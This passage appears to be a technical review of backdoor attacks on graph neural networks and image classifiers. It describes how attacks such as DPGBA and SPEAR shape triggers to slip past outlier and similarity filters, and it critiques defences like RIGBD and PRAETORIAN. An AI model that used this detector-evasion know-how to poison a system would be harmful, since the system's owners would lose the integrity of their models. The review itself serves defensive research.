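GTA and UGBA produce outliers, although neither is designed to. Zhang and Dai explain that a model learns to associate the target class with an outlier more easily than with an ordinary-looking pattern, so a generator trained only to raise the success rate will end up producing outliers. When they plotted the features of PubMed's nodes in two dimensions, the triggers from both attacks lay far from the clean nodes.

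A linear model shows why large values are easier to learn. Suppose that the trigger sets one feature to the value $x$, and that the model multiplies this feature by a weight $w$. If $e$ is the model's error on a poisoned example and $\eta$ is the size of a training step, one step changes the weight by $\eta e x$. The output on the next triggered example then changes by

$$(\eta e x)\cdot x=\eta e x^2$$

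A value ten times larger has a hundred times the effect per training step, as long as the error is the same. Large values also remain noticeable after a graph neural network averages them with those of many neighbours. If clean nodes never have these values, training on clean nodes does little to weaken the rule, as in Manoj and Blum's example of a feature that is zero in all clean data.

Very high feature values make triggers more effective, even when those values occur in real data. *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) tested triggers that change a node's own features to values found among nodes of the target class. The highest of these values gave the best attack success rate, and random ones were generally second. The lowest values did worst overall, perhaps because the lowest value of a word feature is usually zero, which adds nothing to the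 model's output.

An attacker who wants to avoid outlier detection must therefore give up the patterns that a model learns most easily. SBA-Gen, for example, passes OD on every graph but never succeeds more than 45.3% of the time.

### DPGBA: training triggers against a detector

DPGBA trains its trigger generator against a detector. The detector learns to tell trigger nodes from clean ones, while the generator learns to produce triggers that the detector classifies as clean. Zhang and Dai use only typical nodes as the clean examples, because real graphs contain some natural outliers, and a detector trained to classify those as clean would also accept triggers that resemble them.

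This constraint alone made the attack weaker than GTA and UGBA. DPGBA compensates with additional training goals that make different triggered nodes look alike to the model and resemble members of the target class. Without the detector, OD eliminated almost all the triggers. When the researchers kept the detector but removed the additional goals, the attack's success rate fell, whether or not OD was applied. The detector takes the attacker little extra time. Training on OGB-arxiv took 61 seconds, compared with 38 for GTA and 42 for UGBA.

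Zhang and Dai also compared the reconstruction errors of clean and trigger nodes on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. The errors for DPGBA's triggers lay close to the average for clean nodes, far from the top 3% that OD deletes. The total variation distance $d$ between the two sets of scores could still be large if the triggers cluster more tightly around the average than clean nodes do, but a cutoff at the top of the range cannot use that difference.

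Five other graph outlier detectors did no better than DOMINANT. Across all six detectors and four graphs, DPGBA's success rate stayed between 90.9% and 98.6%, and the largest drop was 3.4 points. At least five of the six detectors rely on autoencoders, so these are not six independent tests.

A check much simpler than an autoencoder might catch the triggers on Cora. The real features in Cora are all 0 or 1, and Zhang and Dai describe rounding a trigger's links to 0 or 1 but not its features. If the generated features keep fractional values, a program that checks the data format could reject them without machine learning. The experiments do not include such a check.

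### Passing one filter and failing the other

DPGBA's detector checks whether a trigger node is typical of the graph, but not whether it suits the victim it attaches to. An ordinary paper on databases, for example, is still an odd neighbour for a paper on computer vision. Ding and colleagues tested Prune against each attack, including their own, SPEAR, which changes features without adding edges. Each cell gives the ASR without a defence, then with Prune.

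| Attack | Cora | PubMed | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Gen | 44.7% → 19.6% | 29.2% → 21.0% | 47.5% → 0.02% |
| GTA | 91.8% → 0.1% | 92.5% → 23.4% | 75.0% → 0% |
| UGBA | 96.1% → 97.4% | 93.2% → 91.0% | 97.4% → 94.8% |
| DPGBA | 95.7% → 17.0% | 95.6% → 64.3% | 94.7% → 0% |
| SPEAR | 98.9% → 97.8% | 95.0% → 96.7% | 97.0% → 98.7% |

The older filter therefore stopped DPGBA on OGB-arxiv and weakened it on the other two graphs. But on Flickr, which Ding and colleagues did not use, *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* found that DPGBA still succeeded 91.7% of the time under Prune, even though its trigger nodes matched their neighbours poorly. Prune cuts a fixed share of edges, starting with those that join the least similar nodes, so it misses a trigger if too many genuine edges join nodes that are even less alike.

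Zhang and Dai anticipated this problem by adding UGBA's similarity requirement to DPGBA. The combined attack succeeded 88.6% to 94.7% of the time under Prune across the four graphs. But the OD results printed beside these figures are identical to those for DPGBA without the similarity requirement, so it is unclear whether the combined attack also passes OD. The two requirements may conflict, since a trigger node that must both match its victim and have typical features has less room to carry a signal.

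A defender could run both filters, at the cost of more deleted data. None of these experiments tests the combination.

### Triggers in a node's own features

An attacker can avoid adding suspicious edges by changing only the features of existing nodes. *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) described a trigger that consists only of changed feature values on a single node. SPEAR, which develops this idea, changes 2% of a node's features or five features, whichever is more. That is 10 of 500 features on PubMed and 5 of 128 on OGB-arxiv. The poisoned training nodes still have false labels. Ding and colleagues report that the attack remains highly effective on OGB-arxiv when it can change only one feature.

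As the table shows, Prune slightly increased SPEAR's success rate on PubMed and OGB-arxiv. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* found increases on three of the four graphs. A likely reason is that cutting edges leaves a trigger in the node's own features untouched while removing neighbours that dilute it. Suppose SPEAR raises one feature of a node to 1.0, and the same feature is 0.2 in each of its four neighbours. The average over all five nodes is 0.36. If Prune cuts two of the edges, the average rises to 0.47, so the trigger has more influence.

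Prune may well cut such edges, because SPEAR's victims can differ sharply from their neighbours. On OGB-arxiv, victims' average similarity to their neighbours was 0.09, against 0.81 for clean nodes. On Flickr, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.31 and 0.32. Ding and colleagues include a term meant to keep the altered features close to the originals, but the formula as printed favours larger changes, probably because of a sign error. On OGB-arxiv, low similarity would be a clear signal for a filter that deleted or flagged nodes, but Prune uses it only to cut edges.

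OD was somewhat more effective. SPEAR's success rate fell from 98.9% to 96.3% on Cora, from 95.0% to 92.0% on PubMed and from 97.0% to 88.9% on OGB-arxiv. The filter sums the error over all features, so errors on a few altered ones can add little to the total when there are hundreds of normal ones. This may explain why the drop was largest on OGB-arxiv, which has the fewest features. Feature triggers are also harder to remove at test time. If the trigger is three fake accounts, the filter can delete them and the model can still classify the account they were attached to, but if the trigger is in the account itself, the filter would have to delete the node that the model is supposed to classify.

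To change a node's features, an attacker must control that node. In a payment network, a fraudster can edit their own profile but not their credit record. Ding and colleagues allow for this by excluding sensitive features from the attack. The attacker must also change the features and labels of some training nodes, which may be harder than registering fake accounts.

### Clean-label attacks on nodes

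In *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe CGBA, an attack that combines a feature trigger with correct labels. It changes 5% of the features of some training nodes that already belong to the target class. They present it as the first clean-label attack on node classification, but *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* appeared a year earlier.

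Correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant. If a paper on databases has the label "databases", the model can learn the label from the paper's ordinary features without using the trigger. CGBA therefore poisons nodes that are hard for a model to classify, where the trigger provides more useful information. It also keeps the altered nodes similar to their neighbours and to their original versions.

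Xia and colleagues tested the attack on Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer, another graph of scientific papers. They poisoned 2% of the training nodes on Cora and CiteSeer and 1% on PubMed. Besides Prune, they used Isolate, which cuts suspicious edges and disconnects the nodes at their ends. The table compares CGBA's success rate with UGBA's.

| Graph | Attack | No defence | Prune | Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
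| Cora | UGBA | 92.6% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| Cora | CGBA | 98.9% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| CiteSeer | UGBA | 94.5% | 85.0% | 91.1% |
| CiteSeer | CGBA | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| PubMed | UGBA | 89.7% | 83.9% | 89.4% |
| PubMed | CGBA | 96.7% | 96.6% | 95.6% |

The paper's text says that the defences increased CGBA's success rate on Cora and PubMed, but these figures show small decreases. Either way, the two filters did not stop the attack. Discarding the labels of suspicious nodes would not help the way it does against other attacks, because CGBA uses no false labels.

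Both filters examine similarity between neighbours, which CGBA tries to preserve. Xia and colleagues did not test outlier detection, so the results do not show whether an autoencoder would flag the altered features. CGBA also uses the same trigger on every node, so a filter that searched for combinations of values that recur within one class might find it.

### Attacks on whole graphs

In whole-graph classification, each sample is a complete graph, so a filter must keep or delete the entire graph. Wang and colleagues compared their attack, DPSBA, with earlier ones on AIDS, a dataset of 2,000 graphs of molecules studied in AIDS research. They poisoned 5% of the training graphs and scored the results with SIGNET, which detects unusual graphs. They also ran the earlier attacks with correct labels, which DPSBA always uses.

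| Trigger | ASR, wrong labels | Detector's AUC, wrong labels | ASR, correct labels | Detector's AUC, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph (ER-B) | 85.4% | 0.981 | 37.1% | 0.610 |
| Changed links at unimportant nodes (LIA) | 85.5% | 0.972 | 57.6% | 0.594 |
| Learned subgraph (GTA) | 93.2% | 0.993 | 91.9% | 0.981 |
| Rare pattern of links (Motif) | 92.7% | 0.997 | 84.4% | 0.977 |
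| Common pattern of links (Motif-S) | 56.1% | 0.894 | 1.8% | 0.719 |
| DPSBA | – | – | 94.8% | 0.727 |

The rare and common patterns show the same trade-off between attack strength and disguise as the node attacks. A pattern that rarely occurs in clean molecules is easy for a model to learn but also easy for a detector to find. A common pattern is harder to detect, but it is also harder for the model to associate with the target class, because many clean molecules outside that class contain it.

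Keeping the correct labels made the random subgraph much harder to detect but lowered its success rate by 48 points. It lowered GTA's success rate only slightly, but GTA's trigger remained almost perfectly detectable, so wrong labels were not the main reason GTA stood out.

DPSBA trains its triggers against two detectors, one for the structure of a graph and one for its features. Without these detectors, its success rate on AIDS rose to 99.5%, but SIGNET's AUC rose to 0.937. On PROTEINS, a collection of protein graphs, the detectors reduced the success rate more than on AIDS, from 90.9% to 73.9%, while lowering SIGNET's AUC from 0.902 to 0.601. DPSBA also reduced clean accuracy on PROTEINS by 3.3 to 4.9 points, depending on the classifier, a drop that a developer might notice.

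The triggers were harder to detect than earlier ones, but they could still be distinguished from clean data. On AIDS, the AUC was 0.727 with SIGNET and 0.865 and 0.315 with two other detectors, OCGIN and GLocalKD. By the upper limit on AUC given earlier, 0.865 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.48, ignoring sampling error. GLocalKD usually rated poisoned graphs as more normal than clean ones, so a defender who knew this could reverse its scores and obtain an AUC of 0.685. Even good detection may not be enough, since Wang and colleagues report that deleting the 5% of graphs with the highest SIGNET scores hardly weakened the attack.

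A trigger is hard to disguise in a whole-graph sample, partly because these graphs are small. DPSBA's trigger has four nodes, and the average graph in the AIDS dataset has fewer than 16, so the trigger makes up about a quarter of an average graph. In the OGB-arxiv experiments, trigger nodes made up about 1.2% of one large graph.

### What makes graphs harder to filter than images

A trigger in a photograph has to fit into an existing grid of pixels, each with a limited range of values, whereas someone attacking a graph model can often create entire nodes and choose their features and some of their links. This freedom produces conspicuous outliers when the attacker ignores detection, as with GTA, but it also gives a more careful attacker many ways to match whatever statistic a filter checks.

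Human review helps little because people can seldom judge a node by looking at it, so a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a filter was right to flag one.

The similarity between clean nodes and their neighbours also varies widely across datasets. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports averages of 0.18 on Cora, 0.26 on PubMed, 0.32 on Flickr and 0.83 on OGB-arxiv. A cutoff of 0.5 might look reasonable on OGB-arxiv, but it would flag at least 64% of the clean nodes on Cora. Prune and OD avoid this problem by removing a fixed percentage of edges or nodes, but this means they remove some even from a clean graph.

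Finally, nodes in a graph influence one another, so deleting one changes what the model learns about all its neighbours, whereas deleting a photograph from a training set leaves the other photographs unchanged. A mistaken deletion can therefore affect the classification of nodes that the filter never flagged. Neighbours also affect the filter's own scores, because autoencoders such as DOMINANT pass messages between nodes. A trigger node can make its victim look unusual, while ordinary neighbours can make the trigger node look more normal.

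## What remains after poisoned data are removed and the model is retrained

Deleting poisoned data can fail for two reasons. The filter may miss some of the poison, and the new model learns the backdoor from what is left. Even if the filter finds all of it, the trigger may still work because it misleads models trained without it, as the fake accounts did in the payment-network example. We can call this effect the trigger's direct influence.

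### Triggers that work on a clean model

Zhang and colleagues measured direct influence with DPGBA, the attack that trains its triggers to look like ordinary nodes. They removed all the triggers from the training graph, trained a two-layer graph convolutional network on the rest, and then attached triggers to test nodes as usual. The table also shows the attack's success rate when the triggers stay in the training data.

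| Graph | ASR, triggers in training data | ASR, triggers removed | Chance, according to Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.72% | 34.72% | 14.29% |
| OGB-arxiv | 95.63% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

They conclude that removing triggers from the training data is not enough. This is plausible because DPGBA's triggers imitate the neighbours of target-class nodes, and a model trained on a citation graph learns to treat such neighbours as evidence of that class. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* makes the same argument about DPGBA without measuring the effect. But the table supports the conclusion much better for Cora than for OGB-arxiv, where perfect removal would have stopped nearly all of the attack.

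Chance here means one divided by the number of classes, which is the right baseline only for a model that guesses at random. How often a trained model chooses the target class without a trigger depends on the size of that class and on whether the test includes nodes that belong to it. Cora's classes range from 180 to 818 papers, or 7% to 30% of the graph. If the target were the largest class and the test included its members, a model unaffected by the trigger would still assign about 30% of the test nodes to that class, so the trigger would explain only about five points of the 34.72%. If the test left out members of the target class, the baseline would be nearer 3%, because the model misclassifies about 16% of nodes and each error can fall into any of six wrong classes. The trigger would then explain more than 30 points. Zhang and colleagues do not say which class was the target or whether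 they left out its members.

A better control would use the same clean model and the same test nodes, excluding those in the target class, and compare how often the model predicts the target class with and without the trigger. The difference between the two rates is the trigger's direct influence. Tran and colleagues' grey pixel test came close, since it counted only triggered aeroplanes and compared the retrained model with one trained on clean data. The same control would also reveal any leftover false labels. Zhang and colleagues describe the graph without triggers as clean, but if the victims had kept their false labels, the model would have favoured the target class on all nodes, triggered or not.

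Another useful test would be to attach genuine members of the target class to the test nodes in place of triggers. If these changed as many predictions as the triggers did, the model would simply be inferring a node's class from its neighbours, as it should on a citation graph. Training it to ignore such neighbours would then reduce its accuracy on clean data.

Yang and colleagues found a different sign of the triggers' direct influence in a version of DPGBA that they had optimised against their own defence. When the test graph contained these triggers, a model trained on a clean graph classified only 66.15% of untriggered nodes correctly, compared with 71.56% for an undefended model trained on the poisoned graph. The triggers in the test graph were therefore enough to cause the errors without poisoned training data. Message passing spreads their influence to nodes they are not attached to.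 The test measured overall accuracy, so it does not show how many of the errors favoured the target class.

### Poison that the filter misses

Zhang and colleagues also measured what happens when a defence misses most of the poison. Their defence, RIGBD, flags nodes whose predictions change sharply when edges are removed at random. With deliberately weak settings on OGB-arxiv, it found 17.4% of the victim nodes in the DPGBA attack, or about 98 of 565. When the researchers deleted these nodes and trained a normal network on the rest, the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. When they instead kept the same detections but used RIGBD's own training, which lowers the model's confidence in the target class for flagged victims, the success rate fell to 1.86%.

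With no triggers left in the training data, the same attack on the same graph succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 80% after the defence removed the poison it detected and the model was retrained. The 467 victims the defence missed therefore account for about 75 of the 80 percentage points.

Finding a larger share of the victims might not have made deletion much more effective, because a backdoor needs few examples. Two groups varied the number of DPGBA victims on Cora and measured the success rate without a defence:

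| Victims in training | ASR, Zhang and colleagues | ASR, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.8% | 92.4% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 96.6% |
| 40 | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| 80 | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| 160 | 99.1% | 98.7% |

A filter that found 150 of 160 victims would have a detection rate of 94%, but the remaining ten could be enough for an attack success rate near 90%. Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of 74.8% with ten victims and only one trigger node on each, so the attack could remain mostly effective even if the filter also deleted two of the three nodes in every trigger.

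However, the ten victims in these tests had not been through a filter, and victims that a filter misses may be weaker. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RIGBD finds the most effective triggers first, since these change predictions the most. That would explain why the 467 missed victims on OGB-arxiv gave an attack success rate of only 80%, while 565 gave 96%. The number of examples an attack needs also varies. In Dai and colleagues' tests, 80 victims were too few for GTA on OGB-arxiv.

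Robust training works better when some poison is missed because it trains the model to ignore the detected triggers. Zhang and colleagues argue that the missed triggers resemble the detected ones, so a model that learns to discount some of them discounts the others too. RIGBD missed about a third of the 240 victims in a test on PubMed and still reduced the attack's success rate to 0.01%. The defence in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* found 86% of DPGBA's victims on OGB-arxiv but only 69% of its trigger nodes, and the attack's success rate after robust training was 0.06%.

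With its normal settings on the OGB-arxiv dataset, the RIGBD defence found 90.5% of the nodes poisoned by the DPGBA attack. Zhang and colleagues compared the full defence with a remove-only version, which deletes the flagged nodes and then trains normally. Attacks succeeded less often against the full defence, whether one edge or two joined each trigger to its target node.

The two-edge case also shows that deletion works better with better detection. A simpler detector drops one edge at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. It misses many triggers attached by two edges, because the second edge keeps the trigger connected when the first is dropped. Deletion based on RIGBD's random edge dropping gave an attack success rate almost 40% lower than deletion based on this simpler detector.

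### Deletion when detection is nearly complete

Yang and colleagues made the same comparison for four attacks on four graphs. Their defence, PRAETORIAN, detects nodes that strongly influence their neighbours or are unusually easy to predict from them, then trains the model not to link these nodes with the target class. The attacks' average success rate was 85.01% without a defence and 0.55% with the full defence. It was still 66.07% with a remove-only version, which deletes the detected nodes and retrains normally. Robust training on the victims alone worked better than deletion but less well than robust training on both victims and trigger nodes.

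This is surprising because PRAETORIAN found 94.6% of the victims and 91.2% of the trigger nodes on average. Some individual results were weaker. On PubMed it found 75.6% of GTA's victims, missing about 10 of 40, and on OGB-arxiv it found 86.6% of DPGBA's, missing about 76 of 565. The evidence from Cora suggests that this many missed victims could be enough to preserve a backdoor.

But missed poison cannot explain the whole 66%. In six of the 16 combinations of attack and graph, PRAETORIAN found every victim and every trigger node. The published averages imply a minimum for how well the attacks survived deletion in those six, provided that deletion did not raise the success rate in the other ten:

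| Combinations | Number | Average ASR, no defence | Average ASR after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 85.0% | 66.1% |
| Some poison missed | 10 | 79.5% | at most 79.5% |
| All poison found | 6 | 94.2% | at least 43.7% |

The last figure follows from the other two. The 16 cases total about 1,057 (16 × 66.07), and the ten incomplete ones can contribute at most 795, which leaves 262 for the six complete ones, an average of at least 43.7%. Deletion can occasionally help an attack, as Prune did with SPEAR, but even if it had raised all ten incomplete cases to 100%, the six complete ones would still average at least 9.5%.

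Direct influence is the most likely explanation. PRAETORIAN filters only the training graph, so every test trigger reaches the retrained model. The six cases include UGBA on Cora and both GTA and SBA on Flickr, as well as DPGBA. A trigger can mislead a clean model without imitating the target class, because extreme feature values can also dominate an average, as the fake account with the value 2.6 did.

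Some of the apparent successes may not be caused by triggers. Three of the six cases are on Flickr, where a clean model classifies fewer than half of the nodes correctly and may put many of them in the target class anyway. With no defence in place, SBA succeeded 90.0% of the time on Flickr in Yang and colleagues' tests, while a version of the same attack succeeded 0% of the time in Zhang and Dai's earlier tests. Such a large gap suggests that the choice of target class, or some other detail of the set-up, greatly affected the results. Yang and colleagues exclude nodes that already belong to the target class, which removes one source of inflated rates, but they do not report how often the retrained models assigned the tested nodes to that class without a trigger.

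### The backdoor region in image models

In Tran and colleagues' image experiments, little of the backdoor survived retraining from scratch when deletion left few poisoned pictures. If a defender repairs the trained model instead, the original trigger may stop working while the model still responds to other patterns. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) explain this with the idea of a backdoor region.

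ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 photograph to 512 numbers, called features, and uses these to compute a score for each class. Many different changes to the pixels can therefore produce the same change in the features. The trigger moves a picture into a part of this feature space, called the backdoor region, where the model assigns the target class. Any other pattern that moves pictures into this region will also activate the backdoor, even if it looks nothing like the trigger.

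Let $\varphi$ be the features of a clean picture, $d$ the direction in which the trigger moves them, and $w_t$ the weights that the model uses to score the target class. Moving the features a distance $s$ along $d$ changes the score to

$$w_t\cdot(\varphi+s\,d)=w_t\cdot\varphi+s\,(w_t\cdot d)$$

Suppose $w_t\cdot d=2$ and the trigger moves the features by 5. The target class's score then rises by 10, which may be enough to make it the model's prediction. A repair might reduce the trigger's effect on the features from 5 to 0.5, so the score rises by only 1 and the trigger stops working. But if $w_t\cdot d$ is still 2, another pattern that moves the features by 5 still raises the score by 10.

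Abad and colleagues tested the idea on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures by changing the features directly. The model gave the target class an average probability of about 7% with the clean features. This rose to about 90% when they moved the features 60% of the way towards their triggered position, and to nearly 100% when they moved them all the way. The result supports the claim that a shift in that direction activates the backdoor. The claim that alternative triggers must exist is less secure, because although they call their argument a theoretical proof, it rests on assumptions about how features behave in many dimensions.

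They then repaired backdoored models and searched for other patterns that produced the target class. Two of the repairs, BAN and NAD, train the model further. BAN disturbs the model's neurons during this training, and NAD uses a clean model as a guide. The table shows success rates after each repair on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%.

| Original trigger | Original trigger after BAN | Other patterns after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Other patterns after NAD |
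|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended picture (Blend) | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warped image (WaNet) | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Different in each image (Input-Aware) | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

According to the paper's introduction, other patterns succeed more than 90% of the time after repairs reduce the original trigger's success rate to chance, which is higher than the 63% to 87% measured for BAN and NAD. A third repair, which trained the model on triggered pictures with correct labels, reduced the original trigger's success rate to roughly chance for every attack except Input-Aware, but the other patterns often remained highly effective.

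Each of these patterns is made for one picture and one model, so it is less convenient for an attacker than a sticker that works on any stop sign.

### Could these be ordinary adversarial examples?

Small, calculated changes to a picture can make even an image classifier without a backdoor give almost any chosen label. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. The patterns that survived the repairs might exploit this weakness rather than the backdoor.

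Abad and colleagues applied the original triggers to models trained without poison and found success rates near chance. This shows that the original triggers have little direct influence on a clean model. However, the researchers did not search the clean models for other patterns, so this control does not rule out that such patterns would have worked just as well there.

Other results in the paper make the simpler explanation more plausible. The researchers ran a standard search for adversarial examples on the backdoored models, aiming at the target class but using no information about the backdoor. On ResNet-18, with the same limit on the size of the changes, this search did slightly better than their own method in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack, and equally well in the other. When they changed pictures in whatever way most easily caused a mistake, the target class was among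 the least common wrong answers, so the backdoor region was not especially close to most pictures.

Abad and colleagues also tried to remove the new patterns by training models on them with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the patterns still succeeded more than 95% of the time for three of the four attacks. They infer that the backdoor region is too broad for this training to eliminate. Ordinary adversarial examples would probably give the same result, since a few rounds of extra training rarely protect a model against them.

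The paper's main argument against this reading is that the patterns move the features in the same direction as the original trigger. But that direction raises the target-class score, and any change that makes the model choose the target class must also raise that score, so some overlap is expected even without a backdoor. One of the paper's definitions also counts everything the model assigns to the target class as part of the backdoor region. That includes genuine members of the class, so reaching the region is no evidence that a pattern uses the backdoor.

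A stronger control would search for patterns of the same size on a clean model with the same architecture and target class. Another would run the search on the backdoored model for a different class. If the search succeeded more often for the backdoored model's target class than in either control, the backdoor would be the likely cause.

Abad and colleagues repaired models that had already learned the backdoor, so even if the backdoor region is real, it would be little evidence of what remains when the poisoned data are deleted and a model is trained from scratch. A new model trained only on clean data has no poisoned examples to learn such a region from, but a model that starts from the backdoored weights may keep it.

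### What better detection could cure

If a defender filters only the training data, perfect detection would lower the attack's success rate to what it is on a clean model. Better detection can remove the excess over that rate, which for DPGBA on OGB-arxiv was about 75 of the 80 percentage points that remained after partial deletion. On Cora, perfect deletion would still leave the 34.72% success rate that Zhang and colleagues measured on the clean model, although some of this may be ordinary error.

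A training-time filter cannot reduce direct influence, however accurate it is. The defender has to either strip triggers from test inputs, which is difficult when the triggers look ordinary, or train the model to discount them. RIGBD's robust training reduced DPGBA's success rate on Cora to 0.01%, far below the clean model's rate. This kind of training needs some correctly identified victims, so detection remains useful even where deletion fails. If the patterns Abad and colleagues found are ordinary adversarial examples, a better filter for poisoned data would not help against them, because poisoned data did not cause the weakness.

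## Graph defences built for triggers that look ordinary

Four recent defences, RIGBD, CoGBD, PRAETORIAN and DShield, first look for suspicious nodes and then train a model to ignore whatever made them suspicious. They check how the model reacts to the trigger, how well a node fits its surroundings, or whether a node's label fits its content. They don't test whether a trigger node looks unusual on its own, because an attack such as DPGBA can train its triggers to pass that test.

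### RIGBD: dropping edges at random

If a trigger is the reason a model puts a victim in the target class, cutting the victim off from the trigger should change the prediction. A clean node's class usually rests on several neighbours that agree, so losing one of them matters less. RIGBD, the defence of Zhang and colleagues, uses this difference:

1. Train a model on the poisoned graph, backdoor included.
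2. Delete each edge with probability $\beta$ and record the model's new prediction for every labelled node. Restore the edges and repeat, $K$ times in all.
3. Score each node by how far its predictions moved.

If $p_i$ is the original prediction for node $i$ and $p_i^k$ the prediction in round $k$, the score is

$$s(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(p_i,\,p_i^k)$$

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With two classes, a victim whose probability for the target class falls from 98% to 10% adds 2.16 to its score, while a clean node whose probability falls from 90% to 85% adds 0.01.

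The method works only if at least one round cuts every edge between the trigger and the victim. With a drop rate of 0.5, the chance of cutting a single trigger edge at least once in five rounds is $1-0.5^5$, or 97%. If two edges connect the trigger to the victim, the same round must cut both, and each round has a 25% chance of doing so.

| Edges between trigger and victim | Chance of full separation in 5 rounds | In 20 rounds |
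|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 76% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 49% | 93% |

The main experiments use 20 rounds. The three-edge case is realistic, as Yang and colleagues found that DPGBA learned to attach its triggers by three edges on OGB-arxiv but by one on Cora. By the same arithmetic, a drop rate of 0.1 and two rounds give a 19% chance of cutting a single trigger edge, which explains why RIGBD found only 17.4% of victims in the weak setting.

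A higher drop rate is not always better. When a round deletes all of a node's edges, RIGBD restores them, because the model would otherwise have no neighbours left to use. For a victim with one real neighbour and one trigger edge, the chance that a round removes only the trigger edge is 25% at a drop rate of 0.5 and 9% at 0.9. This may be why RIGBD found slightly fewer victims at 0.9 than at 0.7.

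### Keeping clean nodes stable

Random deletion could also disturb clean nodes. To limit this, RIGBD's detection model leaves out each node's own features and averages only over its neighbours. This means dropping the identity matrix $I$ from the graph convolutional network formula given earlier. Suppose a node has the value 0.2 and four neighbours with 0.6 each. Removing two neighbours lowers the average that includes the node itself from 0.52 to 0.47, while the average over neighbours alone stays at 0.6.

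Zhang and colleagues prove that, on average, deletion leaves a clean node's internal representation $h_i$ unchanged by one such layer. The proof treats the number of remaining neighbours as if it always equalled its expected value. A further theorem limits how far one round can stray from the average:

$$P\big(\|h_i^k-\mathbb{E}[h_i]\|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2M\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,t^2}{2\rho^2B^2M}\right)$$

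Here $n$ is the number of neighbours left, $M$ the number of features, $B$ the largest feature value and $\rho$ the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector. The two representations are at most $2\rho B\sqrt{M}$ apart. Putting that distance into the formula gives $2Me^{-2n}$, which for Cora's 1,433 features is below 1 only when at least four neighbours remain. An average Cora node starts with four neighbours and has two after losing half its edges, so the theorem gives no useful bound for it. The theorem becomes useful for nodes with dozens of neighbours.

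The measurements are more convincing. Against UGBA on Cora, clean nodes with one to three neighbours had average scores of 0.51 to 0.66 over ten rounds, while victims averaged 12.70. The gap was narrower on three small graphs with little homophily. On one of them, Texas, clean nodes averaged 0.65 to 1.48 and victims averaged 4.10. RIGBD found 80% of DPGBA's victims there, but three in ten of the nodes it flagged were clean.

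### RIGBD's cutoff, loss and results

RIGBD can be used without knowing how many nodes the attacker poisoned. It ranks the labelled nodes by score and takes the label of the top node as the target class. It then moves down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and flags everything above them. If the labels in ranked order are target, target, databases, target, vision, networks, it flags the first four nodes. On a clean graph the top nodes tend to have mixed labels, so it stops early. Using RIGBD on clean graphs lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points.

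The rule assumes a single target class and depends heavily on the top-ranked node. If that node is clean, RIGBD can identify the wrong target class.

The final model trains on the flagged set $S$ with a different loss from the other labelled nodes:

$$\min_f\;\sum_{v\in S}\log f(v)_t+\sum_{v\notin S}\ell\big(f(v),y_v\big)$$

where $f(v)_t$ is the model's confidence that node $v$ belongs to the target class $t$, and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. The victims keep their triggers during this training, so the model repeatedly meets the trigger and lowers its confidence in the target class. The penalty has no natural stopping point: its value is −2.3 at a confidence of 10% and −6.9 at 0.1%, and it keeps falling. A clean node in the flagged set therefore gets a strong push away from the target class, which does real harm if that is its true class.

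High precision keeps this rare. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results against DPGBA.

| Graph | Victims found | Flagged nodes that were victims | ASR, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100% | 100% | 97.7% → 0.01% | 83.3% → 85.2% |
| PubMed | 85.0% | 91.0% | 98.6% → 0.03% | 85.2% → 84.6% |
| Flickr | 97.9% | 100% | 90.8% → 0% | 44.9% → 43.8% |
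| OGB-arxiv | 90.5% | 93.9% | 95.6% → 0% | 65.7% → 65.2% |

GTA, UGBA and DPGBA each succeeded no more than 0.34% of the time on any of the six graphs. Ten rounds of the method on OGB-arxiv took 0.09 seconds, while dropping every edge individually took 42.56 seconds.

### Why RIGBD fails on SPEAR

SPEAR hides its trigger in a few of the victim's own features. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* tested RIGBD and the paper's own method, CoGBD, against SPEAR. The table gives attack success rates.

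| Graph | No defence | RIGBD | CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.3% | 62.3% | 0% |
| PubMed | 92.8% | 90.0% | 7.3% |
| Flickr | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 96.6% | 96.6% | 0% |

RIGBD looks for victim nodes whose predicted class changes when they lose an edge, but SPEAR uses no trigger edges. When the researchers dropped edges one at a time, the predictions for SPEAR's victims changed no more than those for clean nodes.

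RIGBD's detection model probably makes SPEAR's trigger even harder to detect, because it ignores a node's own features, where SPEAR puts the trigger. In a two-layer network, those features can still reach the node by passing to a neighbour and back, but their effect is weaker. The final classifier is an ordinary network that uses a node's own features directly, so the trigger affects it more strongly than it affects the detection model.

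Zhang and colleagues chose to defend only against attached triggers because it is easier for an attacker to create fake accounts than to edit someone else's profile. This reasoning does not apply to fraudsters who edit their own profiles.

### CoGBD: ordinary alone, odd in context

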